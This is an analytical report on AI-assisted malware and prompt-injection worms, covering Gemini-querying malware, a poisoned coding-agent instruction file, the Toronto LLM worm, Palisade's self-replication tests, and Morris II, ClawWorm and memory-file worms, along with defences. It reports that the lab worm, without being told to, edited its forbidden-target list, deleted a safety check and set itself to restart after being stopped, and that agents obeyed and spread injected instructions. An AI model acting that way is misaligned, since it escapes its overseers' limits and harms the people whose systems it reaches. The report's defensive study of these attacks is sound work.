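In September 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group observed HONESTCUE, a downloader that requests its second-stage code from Gemini. HONESTCUE compiles and runs that code in memory, and the code then fetches another piece of malware. The model supplies one replaceable component, which never has to be saved to the victim's disk. A single account had submitted the samples to VirusTotal, with small changes from one to the next. Google reported no victims and concluded that one person or a small group was probably testing a proof of concept. It noted that the request to Gemini was not malicious in itself, which makes this kind of misuse harder for a provider to recognise.

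PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that ESET first identified, gives the model a larger role. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report, the malware sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen. Gemini answers with an action and a position, and the malware performs the tap or swipe. Early reports described one use for this, keeping the malicious app from being closed. Google thinks the developers intended other uses, because they can change the goal separately from the rest of the request. A model that can interpret the screen helps the attacker because phones arrange their menus differently.

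Google disabled the assets associated with PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it on Google Play. The company does not report how many people, if any, had the malware on their phones.

The same report describes CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which intruders with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. A language model wrote large amounts of useless code in both programs to hide the malicious part. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. The useless code was complete before release, so both programs are fixed-script malware, like the AI-written script that SC Media described.

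*This devious malware scans over 300 apps to build an AI profile* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) describes Dolphin X, a remote-access trojan, which is malware that lets an intruder control a computer from a distance. Dolphin X scans for more than 300 apps and produces an AI profile that helps the hackers decide which victims to pursue. The AI helps them sort through machines they have already infected, rather than work out how to attack a machine.

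### Autumn 2026

By September 2026, reports were describing attacks in which AI agents did the work of the human operator. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's analysts found that one group's agents had broken into a cloud resource and gone on to steal credentials on a large scale. The agents planned and prepared the theft as well as executing it, and the whole operation took less than six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes the attackers as financially motivated and reports that they stole thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

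SecurityBrief US reported another intrusion from Google's research, in which an attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to get into a victim's cloud environment. The attacker then turned on the cloud provider's AI services, set up computers to run AI workloads and requested more graphics hardware. The Nx malware also used its victims' AI, but those victims had already installed the tools themselves.

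The October case involved a coding agent that was already working for its owner. The security firm Forever Security reports in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that it stopped an agent on a customer's machine from installing a malicious package. The agent was following an instruction file in the user's Downloads folder. Developers use such files to tell an agent how to work on a project, and agents read them automatically. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it made the agent change its own configuration, which could lead it to install malware or hand over its login token.

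The file was written for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When Forever Security ran the original in an isolated virtual machine, Codex followed it and ran the malicious package. The firm also reproduced the attack on Anthropic's Claude Code. It says it intervened on the customer's machine before any of the attacker's code ran, so the attempted attack did no known damage.

The victim's model would have read the instructions and acted on them, but the attacker had chosen the steps in advance, and the final step was to install a package of ordinary malware. The firm noticed the attack because the package was already publicly known to be malicious. An unknown package might not have raised the same alert.

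Forever Security says that nobody knew how the file arrived, and infers that a website saved it to the Downloads folder. The firm's own test showed that a website could do this, which makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it. The firm does not name the customer, and its account is the only evidence of the discovery.

Forever Security's estimate of how many people are at risk is also unclear. It says in one passage that half the companies it measured had employees running coding agents, and in another that about half its customers run an agent inside the Downloads folder, which is a much narrower and more alarming claim. The company sells protection against this kind of attack, so outside confirmation would be valuable.

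In November, Otto reported on an AI system called exploit_agent (*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). Google's analysts say such tools succeed on their own but give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces.

At the end of November, Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026) reported that criminals were using fake add-ons for Claude Code to steal developers' passwords and other sensitive data. A fake add-on can do this without using the model. Raz and colleagues cite an earlier example from the security company Kaspersky, in which a package aimed at users of the AI coding tool Cursor stole cryptocurrency. That package was traditional malware. Until someone shows that the November thefts used the victim's model, they are better evidence that AI tools make good bait than that malware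 has become adaptive.

### Is this a new phase?

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", but the five malware families it listed in support are weaker evidence than that phrase suggests. PromptLock was NYU's experiment, and PROMPTFLUX could not compromise anything. FRUITSHELL is a conventional remote-control program containing text meant to get it past AI security tools, and Google describes no case of it querying a model. Of the other two, PROMPTSTEAL used a model to write simple commands, and QUIETVAULT used one to extend a theft that conventional code was already carrying out.

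NYU Tandon nevertheless treats Google's report as confirmation that attackers are building malware similar to PromptLock. The two live cases partly support this, but neither came close to running an entire attack, and PromptLock itself is one of the report's five entries.

Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which had announced the new phase, was more cautious. It wrote that experimental AI techniques in malware had not produced "revolutionary paradigm shifts", and that neither state-backed hackers nor influence campaigns had gained capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. This assessment is close to the sceptical view that most samples are crude, although the group still regarded them as early signs of what attackers would do later. Unit 42's finding that few AI-related samples had reached its customers' machines is also consistent with the sceptical view.

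| Case | Model and who provided it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | GPT-4, from OpenAI | None |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini, from Google | None |
| LAMEHUG/PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen, through Hugging Face | Attackers targeted Ukrainian authorities; losses unknown |
| Nx compromise | AI tools the victims had installed | Stolen credentials made public |
| Ransomware 3.0/PromptLock | gpt-oss, on the researchers' server | None; academic test |
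| HONESTCUE | Gemini, from Google | None reported |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini, from Google | Number of victims unknown |
| October instruction file | The customer's coding agent | None; security firm blocked it |

Only some of this malware is easy to disable. Google could act against PROMPTFLUX because it used Google's own model with a key built into its code. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTSPY's operators can replace its Gemini keys and server addresses remotely, without reinstalling the malware, so blocking one key would not be enough. Malware that queries a private server, as the NYU prototype did, has no provider to cut it off, although defenders can still block the connection if they find it. The early samples were fragile largely because of design choices that other developers can avoid.

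By November 2026, Google was again announcing a turning point, in a Google Threat Intelligence Group report titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The autumn cases are evidence of a change in how attackers work, since a mass theft of credentials in under six hours is well beyond anything LAMEHUG's model did. But the agents in those cases replaced the attacker's staff, so the cases are much weaker evidence about malware that adapts on a victim's machine. For that kind of malware, the clearest examples of a model using information about its surroundings are PROMPTSPY, QUIETVAULT and the NYU prototype.

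Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the move to autonomous attacks together with Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini to counter them. ESET and Forever Security also sell protection. CERT-UA is a government body with no product to promote, though it is reporting on a wartime enemy. The vendors' commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to what a sample could do and whom it harmed than to claims that it was the first of its kind. It doesn't make their technical findings wrong, and Google published details that undercut its own headline.

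The known cases are also a skewed sample. PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY all use Gemini, but that doesn't mean attackers prefer it, because Google is better placed than anyone else to notice its misuse. Malware that queries a private server would not appear in any AI company's records, so the most visible samples may come from less careful authors.

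## Can a computer worm plan a different attack for each machine?

PROMPTFLUX tries to copy itself to other drives, but it uses a language model only to disguise its code. In June 2026, Nicolas Papernot's team at the University of Toronto and several partner institutions reported on a laboratory worm that also uses its model to plan break-ins. In week-long runs, it spread through a test network without human help, generating its attack logic as it went.

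Guan and colleagues built the worm to test whether a small, free model could attack machines across an entire network. Most real attacks rely on published flaws that someone has failed to patch, or on mistakes such as reused passwords, and exploiting those takes less skill than finding new flaws. Public debate about AI and hacking had concentrated on the largest models, which can find flaws that nobody knew about, and many people dismissed small open-weight models as too weak to be a serious threat.

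### The experiment

The researchers built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. It had 25 Linux machines, four Windows servers and four small devices, including a printer and a camera. They planted at least one weakness in each machine. Some were published software flaws, including EternalBlue, which WannaCry used. Others were configuration errors or bad security habits, such as an unchanged default password.

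The worm started from a single computer and knew nothing about the network's layout or weaknesses. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs language models. The model is small by current standards, but it needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Data-centre GPUs of this class cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000, so Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* goes too far in saying the model runs on "normal computers".

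Once the worm had planned an attack and gained administrator control of a machine, it installed a copy of itself there, and that copy started attacking other machines. Copies on machines without a suitable GPU are designed to send their questions to a machine that has one, so even a camera can host a copy.

People had still written much of the worm. Guan and colleagues fixed the order of the stages and supplied ready-made tools for jobs the model did unreliably, such as installing a new copy. They also made the software abandon approaches that kept failing, because the model tended to persist with them. The model worked out what was wrong with each machine and how to exploit it. The researchers withheld the model's name and important parts of the design, and have not released the code. The university is setting up a process for vetting defensive researchers who want access.

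The researchers expected the worm to gain full control of the virtual machines, so they contained it from outside them. The underlying system blocked traffic by default, and a local server provided stored copies of software packages in place of internet access. No copy escaped the laboratory. Containing the worm from outside was a sensible precaution, because it edited its own code several times. Without being instructed to, it removed addresses from a list of machines it was forbidden to attack and deleted a faulty safety check that was preventing new copies from starting.

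### How far it spread

| Stage | Average machines per run | Share of all 33 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worm correctly identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% | – |
| It gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% | 73.8% |
| It launched a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

The worm took over 73.8% of the machines whose weakness it had correctly identified, but news reports have misread this figure. The Hacker News (2026) presents it as a share of the machines the worm "actively targeted", but the worm also attacked machines whose weakness it had misjudged. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, applies "nearly three-quarters" to the whole network, where the correct figure is 70%. A setup error made one machine impossible to exploit in ten of the 15 runs, so the worm did slightly better against the machines it could have taken.

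The worm spread in chains, with computers infected directly from the starting computer as the first generation, computers infected from those as the second, and so on. The longest chain in a run averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two runs.

Most attacks failed. The researchers report that 44% of attempts succeeded, but their counts for each machine add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. Some of the percentages listed beside those counts imply smaller totals, so the researchers may have excluded some attempts. At either rate, the worm covered most of the network largely because its copies kept trying. It compromised one machine on all 15 attempts and another on only one of 54, but it compromised every machine in at least one run.

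The model was better at planning attacks than at carrying them out. It identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts, and did about equally well with published flaws and with configuration errors, for which it had no ready-made description. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, it chose a suitable approach but wrote faulty code or commands. In another quarter of the failures, it identified the type of weakness but could not locate it on the machine.

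This is good evidence that a small model can plan a different attack for each machine. It is weaker evidence that planning made the worm spread, because the team did not run a conventional worm with a large collection of exploits on the same network. Such a worm might have infected many of the machines with published flaws, but it would have had more trouble with the configuration errors, which differ from one machine to the next.

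### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the 33 machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. One flaw was in Marimo, a program for writing and running Python code, and the other two, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, were in the Linux kernel. The worm gained administrator control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines, or 61%. It succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts on the Marimo machine, 13 of 23 on the Copy Fail machine and 15 of 17 on the Dirty Frag machine.

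The model read about these flaws in a searchable collection of published security information that the researchers gave the worm, rather than discovering them itself. For the two Linux flaws, it needed only one document containing public instructions. Goldman writes that the worm could read new advisories online in real time, but the test machines had no internet access. Guan and colleagues' statement that the worm can use new flaws "within hours of disclosure" is therefore a reasonable projection, but they did not test it directly. They did show that defenders can't rely on a model's training date to protect them from newer flaws.

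### Does stolen computing power make attacks free?

Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm would change the economics of hacking. A fixed-script worm costs almost nothing to spread but works on a narrow range of machines. A human intruder can adapt to almost any machine, but that takes hours of skilled work, so intruders concentrate on valuable targets. A worm that uses a commercial model can adapt without skilled labour, but the attacker pays for every request. If the model runs on the victims' GPUs instead, the attacker doesn't pay for each new infection. A machine with no valuable data could then be worth attacking for its computing power or as a route to other machines.

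The experiment demonstrated the parts of this argument separately. In the 15 main runs, the worm did not use stolen computing power. The researchers did not have enough hardware to put a real GPU in each of the five machines meant to have one, so the model ran on a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network. They tested the theft of computing power separately, after giving the worm administrator passwords for the GPU machines. The worm set up the model on those machines and launched a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). When it only had to launch a copy that used the shared pool, it succeeded in 94% of attempts.

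The worm can break into machines and can usually install its model on a suitable one, but the team has not shown it doing both in a single outbreak while running on the machines it captures. They acknowledge that their main results may overstate how fast the worm would spread if the attacker started with only one GPU.

The worm costs the attacker nothing to run, but its capacity is still limited. Each target required hundreds of requests to the model, and the worm took about five days to reach half the network. Over a full week, it added about three machines a day. WannaCry spread around the world in hours because each infection needed only a short, fixed routine. An adaptive worm has to run a model on a captured GPU for each attack, so it can grow faster only by capturing more GPUs or using a more efficient model.

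Suitable GPUs are common in data centres, but not every office has one. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them powerful enough to run the model. Five GPU machines in a network of 33 may still be more than an ordinary company has. The cost argument is strongest for universities, cloud providers and AI companies, where an intruder could capture several of these chips at once.

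### What a defended network would change

Every machine in the test was vulnerable and could reach all the others. None had antivirus software or an active firewall, and nobody was watching for intruders. In a real company, the worm would have to find a few weak machines among many well-maintained ones, and each failed attempt might alert someone. The experiment did not measure how likely the worm would be to succeed under those conditions.

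Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that the worm was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". He pointed out that even basic monitoring could pick up its scanning and repeated failed attacks. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, said in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) that AI systems behave in clumsy and unpredictable ways, which can trigger defences. At least half of the prototype's attacks failed, which would have given defenders many chances to notice it.

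The researchers say they left out stealth on purpose. They gave the worm no tools for hiding and did not tell it to hide, so it left repeated patterns, such as unusual network connections and the same stolen passwords appearing on several machines. A criminal could plausibly direct the same model to conceal itself, and in two runs the worm did arrange, without instructions, for a copy to restart if someone stopped it. But hiding would be another difficult task for a model that already made frequent mistakes, and the experiment does not show how often it would succeed.

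Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing company Dvuln, told Goldman that defenders have another advantage, because a worm that carries its own model has to move very large files around the network. The worm has to send these files mainly to machines that will run the model, since its copies on other machines only exchange messages with them. O'Reilly expects the advantage to shrink as models get smaller.

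Other experts thought the worm was a more serious development. Gary McGraw, who leads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, considered it "bigger than Mythos", a model that Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. He reasoned that anyone can download the kind of model the worm uses. David Lie, a Toronto computer scientist who reviewed the paper but was not on the team, called it a "wake-up call" in an interview for *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026).

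These reactions are compatible because they address different questions. McGraw and Lie are responding to the finding that a freely available model is good enough, which the experiment supports well. Agee and Lahav doubt that the prototype would survive in a defended company, which the experiment did not test. Some claims, however, overstate how helpless defenders would be. Papernot told reporters that stopping such a worm would take "a perfectly secure system", but his team's summary says that even basic divisions within the network would have substantially limited its reach. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University told Live Science that saying the worm could target almost any device is "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because vulnerable software has always exposed devices to attack.

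### Palisade's self-replication study

A month before the Toronto report, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) described a narrower test by a team at Palisade Research, which studies the dangerous capabilities of AI systems. They told an agent to break into a named server and install a complete copy of a model and its supporting software there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Each server ran a web application with one easy flaw and no defences. Breaking in gave the agent a password for the whole machine, which the researchers acknowledge is rare in practice.

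Models often refused the task, and the headline results leave those runs out. Counting refusals as failures changes some comparisons considerably.

| Model | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

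The two Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have no access to their own parameters, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead, and their results measure skill at the task rather than self-replication. Progress between generations was fast. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, had succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and GPT-5, from August 2025, in none of 47.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. Starting from successful copies of the larger Qwen model, they measured success rates of 9% at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. If each step had only one attempt, the chance of completing all three would be about one in a thousand. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three copies, on servers in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This was a single demonstration,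 so it doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed.

The two experiments cover different parts of the problem. Air and colleagues' agent carried its whole model at every step, so it needed servers with large GPUs. It didn't have to search for targets. The Toronto worm searched a varied network and could occupy weak devices, but in its main runs it used the researchers' GPUs. Many copies of it also retried the same targets, so it could spread widely despite a high failure rate.

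### Slowing the spread

Guan and colleagues propose countermeasures that work on the network, because no AI company can cut off a model running on captured machines. The first is to fix weaknesses before a worm finds them. Organisations can use AI to test their own systems, and to check quickly whether a new flaw affects them and whether a patch works. According to The Hacker News, the security company Sysdig saw attackers exploiting the Marimo flaw less than ten hours after its disclosure.

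A single patch could stop WannaCry but won't stop an adaptive worm, though each fix still removes one way in. The worm used only known flaws and common mistakes, so it could not enter a machine that had neither. Many of the planted weaknesses were mistakes that software updates can't fix, so organisations also have to correct unsafe settings and stop reusing passwords. Guan and colleagues suggest running fewer software components on each machine, which leaves fewer places for a weakness.

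The second approach is to limit where a worm can go from a captured machine. Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them. A "zero-trust" design checks every access request for permission, even those from inside the network. Guan and colleagues expect both to help, though they tested the worm only on an undivided network. The Hacker News adds that organisations should isolate GPU machines in particular, since one captured GPU can serve many weaker devices.

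Links between different kinds of machine can sustain an outbreak that neither kind could sustain alone. An outbreak grows if each infection causes more than one new infection on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. If each infected machine infects an average of 0.6 others of its own kind and 0.5 of another kind, each infection causes 1.1 more and the outbreak grows. Cutting the links between the two kinds lowers the figure to 0.6, so the outbreak dies out. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through a similar example with two classes of AI agent, where isolation and controls on what persists in the system together cut the growth figure from 1.092 to 0.381. The inputs are illustrative, so the example does not predict how well segmentation would work against the Toronto worm.

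Cleaning up an outbreak also has to remove every copy of the worm, because surviving copies can reinfect repaired machines. The researchers learned this from a run they excluded from their results. They had accidentally packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm, and it spread unusually fast. After 80 hours they stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. Guan and colleagues recommend that independent reviewers check the containment plan for future experiments of this kind, including how the researchers will shut everything down.

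## Can an injected instruction copy and reword itself from one AI agent to the next?

The Toronto worm used a language model to break into machines, but a worm can also consist entirely of text. Suppose an email tells an AI assistant to include the same instruction in the messages it writes. If the assistant obeys, the instruction reaches other people's assistants, which may do the same, so the attacker only has to send one message. Guan and colleagues distinguish such worms from their own because text worms use the model mainly to spread, not to plan the attack.

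An exact copy of an injected instruction should work as well as the original, but a filter that can detect one copy can detect the rest. If a model paraphrases or summarises the text, the new wording may get past the filter, but it may also lose the instruction.

### Morris II

In the first demonstration, in March 2024, the injected instruction copied itself exactly. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) named their worm Morris II after the internet worm of 1988. The first version worked with images as well as text, according to *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website.

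The targets were email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These assistants store the user's mail and, when drafting a message, search for related emails to add to the model's context window. Morris II spreads when the assistant retrieves the malicious email, follows its instruction and copies that instruction into the new draft. The recipient's assistant stores the message, and the cycle can start again. The instruction also made the model add private information from the user's other emails. This could embarrass the user, but the information went to the message's recipient, not to the attacker.

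In a revised version of the study, Cohen and colleagues built their own assistant on Gemini 1.5 Flash and gave it 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the assistant had 20 emails as context, about one in five of its replies contained both a copy of the worm and private information. The rate was similar when it expanded a user's draft, but lower when it wrote a new email from a subject line, because the search retrieved the malicious message less often. The researchers counted only word-for-word copies, so these figures could miss altered copies that still worked.

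They also passed the worm along chains of 20 employees. They put the malicious email in the context at every step, so the test measured copying alone. More than 90% of attempts succeeded up to the 11th step, but the rate then fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model had to read. At the 20th step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied the worm and added private information nearly every time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 64% of the time. In a separate test of how accurate the stolen information was, 26% of the email addresses in the output were wrong when the model had ten emails to search, and 37% were wrong when it had 100.

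The peer-reviewed version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each infected assistant infected 20 more within one to three days. If the earlier rate of one in five still applied, that would take about 100 emails, all to people with vulnerable assistants. This is plausible for a busy office mailbox but not for most people's.

Morris II was a "zero-click" worm, but Matsuoka points out that this only means the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The assistant still has to store, retrieve and process the message automatically. A user who checks each draft could notice the strange text, but the researchers told Moonlock that human review limits the worm only where people are still involved (*Zero-click worm can exploit ChatGPT, Gemini, and other AI tools*). Nobody has reported Morris II spreading through public email.

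### Later demonstrations

*Prompt Infection* (2024) extended the idea to groups of agents that exchange messages, and found that self-replicating injections worked better than ordinary ones in most scenarios. The self-replicating injections spread faster when agents shared their full message history than when each saw only part of it, according to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025). Labelling messages from other agents significantly reduced infections when combined with other defences. Brodt and colleagues also count AgentHopper, a December 2025 attack on AI coding assistants, as a worm.

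Newer models can still copy injections. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found self-replicating injections in simulated environments (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). According to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, OpenAI found them in June while using GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to adversarially train GPT-5.6. It had given the attacker the extra goal of making a target model repeat the injection in an outgoing channel. GPT-5.4-mini did so through email and files, and GPT-5.5 through Slack.

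OpenAI found no sign of such attacks outside training environments. It now includes self-replication among GPT-Red's goals so that future models learn to resist it. The discovery is good evidence that recent models can copy an injection, but weaker evidence that a worm would spread among them, because the goal was to produce a copy, not to infect a second agent.

### ClawWorm

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. They called the worm ClawWorm when they released the study in March 2026 and later renamed it. Unlike Morris II, the worm makes the agent save the instruction in its own settings, so the infection survives a restart.

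Each trial put an infected agent in contact with a clean one on an isolated network and allowed up to three attempts. The instruction travelled through a web page, an add-on from the platform's marketplace or a direct message. It carried one of three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources or taking orders from a remote server. The team ran 50 trials of each combination of route and task on each of four models, or 1,800 in all, and 64.5% succeeded at every stage. The revised study added a fifth model, Nemotron-3-Super, which brought the total to 2,250 trials and the success rate to 63%.

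| Model | Saved the instruction | Did the harmful task after a restart | Sent the instruction on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Most models that saved the instruction went on to obey it. The main exception was Kimi-K2.5, which often saved the instruction but refused to run the harmful command. It still passed the instruction on more often than it carried out the harmful task, so monitoring for damage would miss some agents that spread the worm.

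On Kimi-K2.5, the worm succeeded on the first attempt 22% of the time and within three attempts 40% of the time. In 90 tests, each with five restarts, no agent removed the instruction on its own after saving it.

The add-on route worked best, with 82% success across the five models, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Success also depended on the harmful task, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it depended entirely on the route. In their trials of direct messages to GLM-5, the worm succeeded 62% of the time when the task was to collect information and 16% when it was to obey a remote server.

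The March version proposed four defences. An agent should give text from strangers less authority than its owner's instructions and check its settings for tampering before loading them. A separate program, not the model, should approve risky actions. The marketplace should review add-ons before offering them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might manipulate the labels that mark where text came from.

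The revised study tested controls that OpenClaw already had. Its sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the worm completely. The controls that could break the cycle were turned off in every public configuration the study examined.

An adapted version of the worm infected agents on another platform, Hermes Agent, at comparable rates, so the weakness isn't specific to OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory because the test channels were unusually quiet. In a real channel, other messages would compete for the agent's attention, and people might notice a request to change its settings.

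### Worms in agents' memory files

Many agents keep notes, task lists and other files that they reread in later sessions. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, wrote a program that searches an agent platform's source code for stored text that ends up in the model's context window. On three open-source platforms, it found 31 places where an agent could save an instruction and later read it back. In 26 of them, the text came back in the user's message, and in the other five, in the system message. Models obeyed more often when the text appeared in the user's message, although the paper gives no rates.

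On all three platforms, an agent saved the instruction, read it back and passed it to another agent without further help from the attacker. Agents with few permissions also got more powerful agents to act for them. The longest chains reached three agents, including one that crossed between platforms. Both models in the study, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied 100% of the time. But Zha and Wang don't report how many trials they ran, and both models are small and old by current standards. The researchers have withheld the platforms' names and other details while the developers prepare fixes.

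This is convincing evidence that such a worm can work, but it doesn't show how often one would succeed. The researchers' warning that a worm could reach every connected agent within minutes is a projection based on how often agents read their files.

In tests of one platform's existing permission settings, turning off messaging stopped the worm from spreading but left the first agent infected. Turning off file writing prevented a lasting infection, but the agent could still pass the instruction on. Only turning off both prevented the spread and the lasting infection, but an agent that can't send messages or write files can't do much useful work.

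Zha and Wang's defence is designed to interrupt the sequence of events that a worm needs to spread through files. An agent writes text influenced by the attacker to a file, a model later reads the file, and the model then takes a high-risk action, such as messaging another agent. The software around the model marks any file that may contain outside influence and stops models with dangerous permissions from reading it. When a model has to read new material from outside, such as an email, the software allows it but then blocks high-risk actions or asks for approval.

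Zha and Wang prove that an attacker's text can't complete this sequence, provided the software checks every relevant read and high-risk action, never loses a mark, starts from files it knows are clean and doesn't let the model remove marks. In their tests, the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated. It would make assistants less convenient to use, because one that had just read a stranger's email would need approval to answer it. They say that ordinary work continued undisturbed, but they publish no measurements of this.

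### When does an outbreak grow?

In epidemiology, the basic reproduction number, or R<sub>0</sub>, is the average number of new infections each infected individual causes when everyone else is still susceptible. If an infected agent messages *c* others and each becomes infected with probability *p*, then R<sub>0</sub> = *c* × *p*.

If an infected agent messages ten others, each with a 0.2 chance of infection, it infects an average of two, so R<sub>0</sub> is 2. On average, those two infect four more, and those four infect eight. If a filter stops 60% of transmissions, R<sub>0</sub> falls to 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The outbreak then dies out after reaching an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. In this example, a filter only has to stop more than half of transmissions to bring R<sub>0</sub> below 1.

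This calculation assumes that each agent sends its ten messages once and then stops, but an agent that saves the instruction can keep sending it. Zhang and colleagues assume that each infected agent meets five others per cycle of interaction, which gives an "R<sub>0</sub>" of 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2 for Kimi-K2.5. These figures count new infections per cycle. In their main projection, operators clean up 5% of infected agents in each cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. Over the life of an infection, Kimi-K2.5's figure is therefore closer to 40, and a filter would have to stop more than 97.5% of transmissions.

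Cleaning up infected agents also reduces how many end up infected. In the same projection, about 95% of agents running Kimi-K2.5 end up infected if operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, and 37% if they clean up half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleanup alone can't prevent widespread infection. By their formula, however, the outbreak would die out if operators cleaned up more than two-thirds of infected Kimi-K2.5 agents per cycle, or about 81% of those running MiniMax-M2.5. That would be very demanding, but possible if a cycle is long.

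Agents also spread infections unevenly, which an average doesn't show. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that, among agents infected early enough to have had time to spread the worm, 43% infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 62% of further infections. When spread is this uneven, many outbreaks die out by chance even if R<sub>0</sub> is above 1, but an outbreak that reaches a well-connected agent can grow quickly. Protecting those few well-connected agents could limit spread more than giving every agent a slightly better filter.

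The formula also treats each infection as an independent event with a fixed probability, but agents running the same model with the same instructions are likely to fail together. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that such shared causes, repeated contacts and capacity limits can shift the point at which an outbreak grows. It concludes that operators have to estimate R<sub>0</sub> for each deployment rather than infer it from a single-step test. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the longest chain came from one of the less susceptible models, so a model's resistance to one message is a poor guide to how far a worm can travel.

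Even a correct R<sub>0</sub> does not measure how fast an injected instruction spreads. The typical time between one infection and the next in that study was the same for every model, mainly because it depended on how often agents were scheduled to take a turn.

### Does rewording help or hurt the worm?

The studies differ in what reached the next agent.

| Study | What the next agent received |
|---|---|
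| Cohen and colleagues, Morris II | A word-for-word copy |
| Zhang and colleagues, web page or add-on | A link or package containing the same text each time |
| Zhang and colleagues, direct message | Text that the previous model had written out, often with changes |
| Zha and Wang | Text designed to keep its effect when a model summarised it |

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that rewording can weaken an injected instruction as it spreads. They ran 30 chains of up to five steps for each of three routes (direct messages, add-ons and web pages), apparently all on MiniMax-M2.5, their default model. In single trials on that model, direct messages had been the most successful route, at 96%, compared with 91% for add-ons and 66% for web pages. In the chains, they were the least successful, working in 74% of steps, compared with 96% for add-ons and 86% for web pages. Direct-message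 chains averaged 3.0 steps, compared with 4.8 for add-ons and 4.1 for web pages. As models rewrote the text, orders became suggestions and directions grew vague. The routes also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewording, but gradual loss of meaning is a likely reason for the reversal.

Defenders could cause this loss deliberately. According to Moonlock, the Morris II researchers suggested having assistants rephrase their entire output so that no working copy remained. They also built a detector that raises an alarm when a model's output is too similar to the emails it has read. In its main test, the detector caught every copy and raised a false alarm for about one in 66 harmless emails. It was less accurate on emails from a different source, and they didn't test it against attackers who knew about it. A reworded copy would resemble the original less,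 so it might escape this detector even though rephrasing had weakened it.

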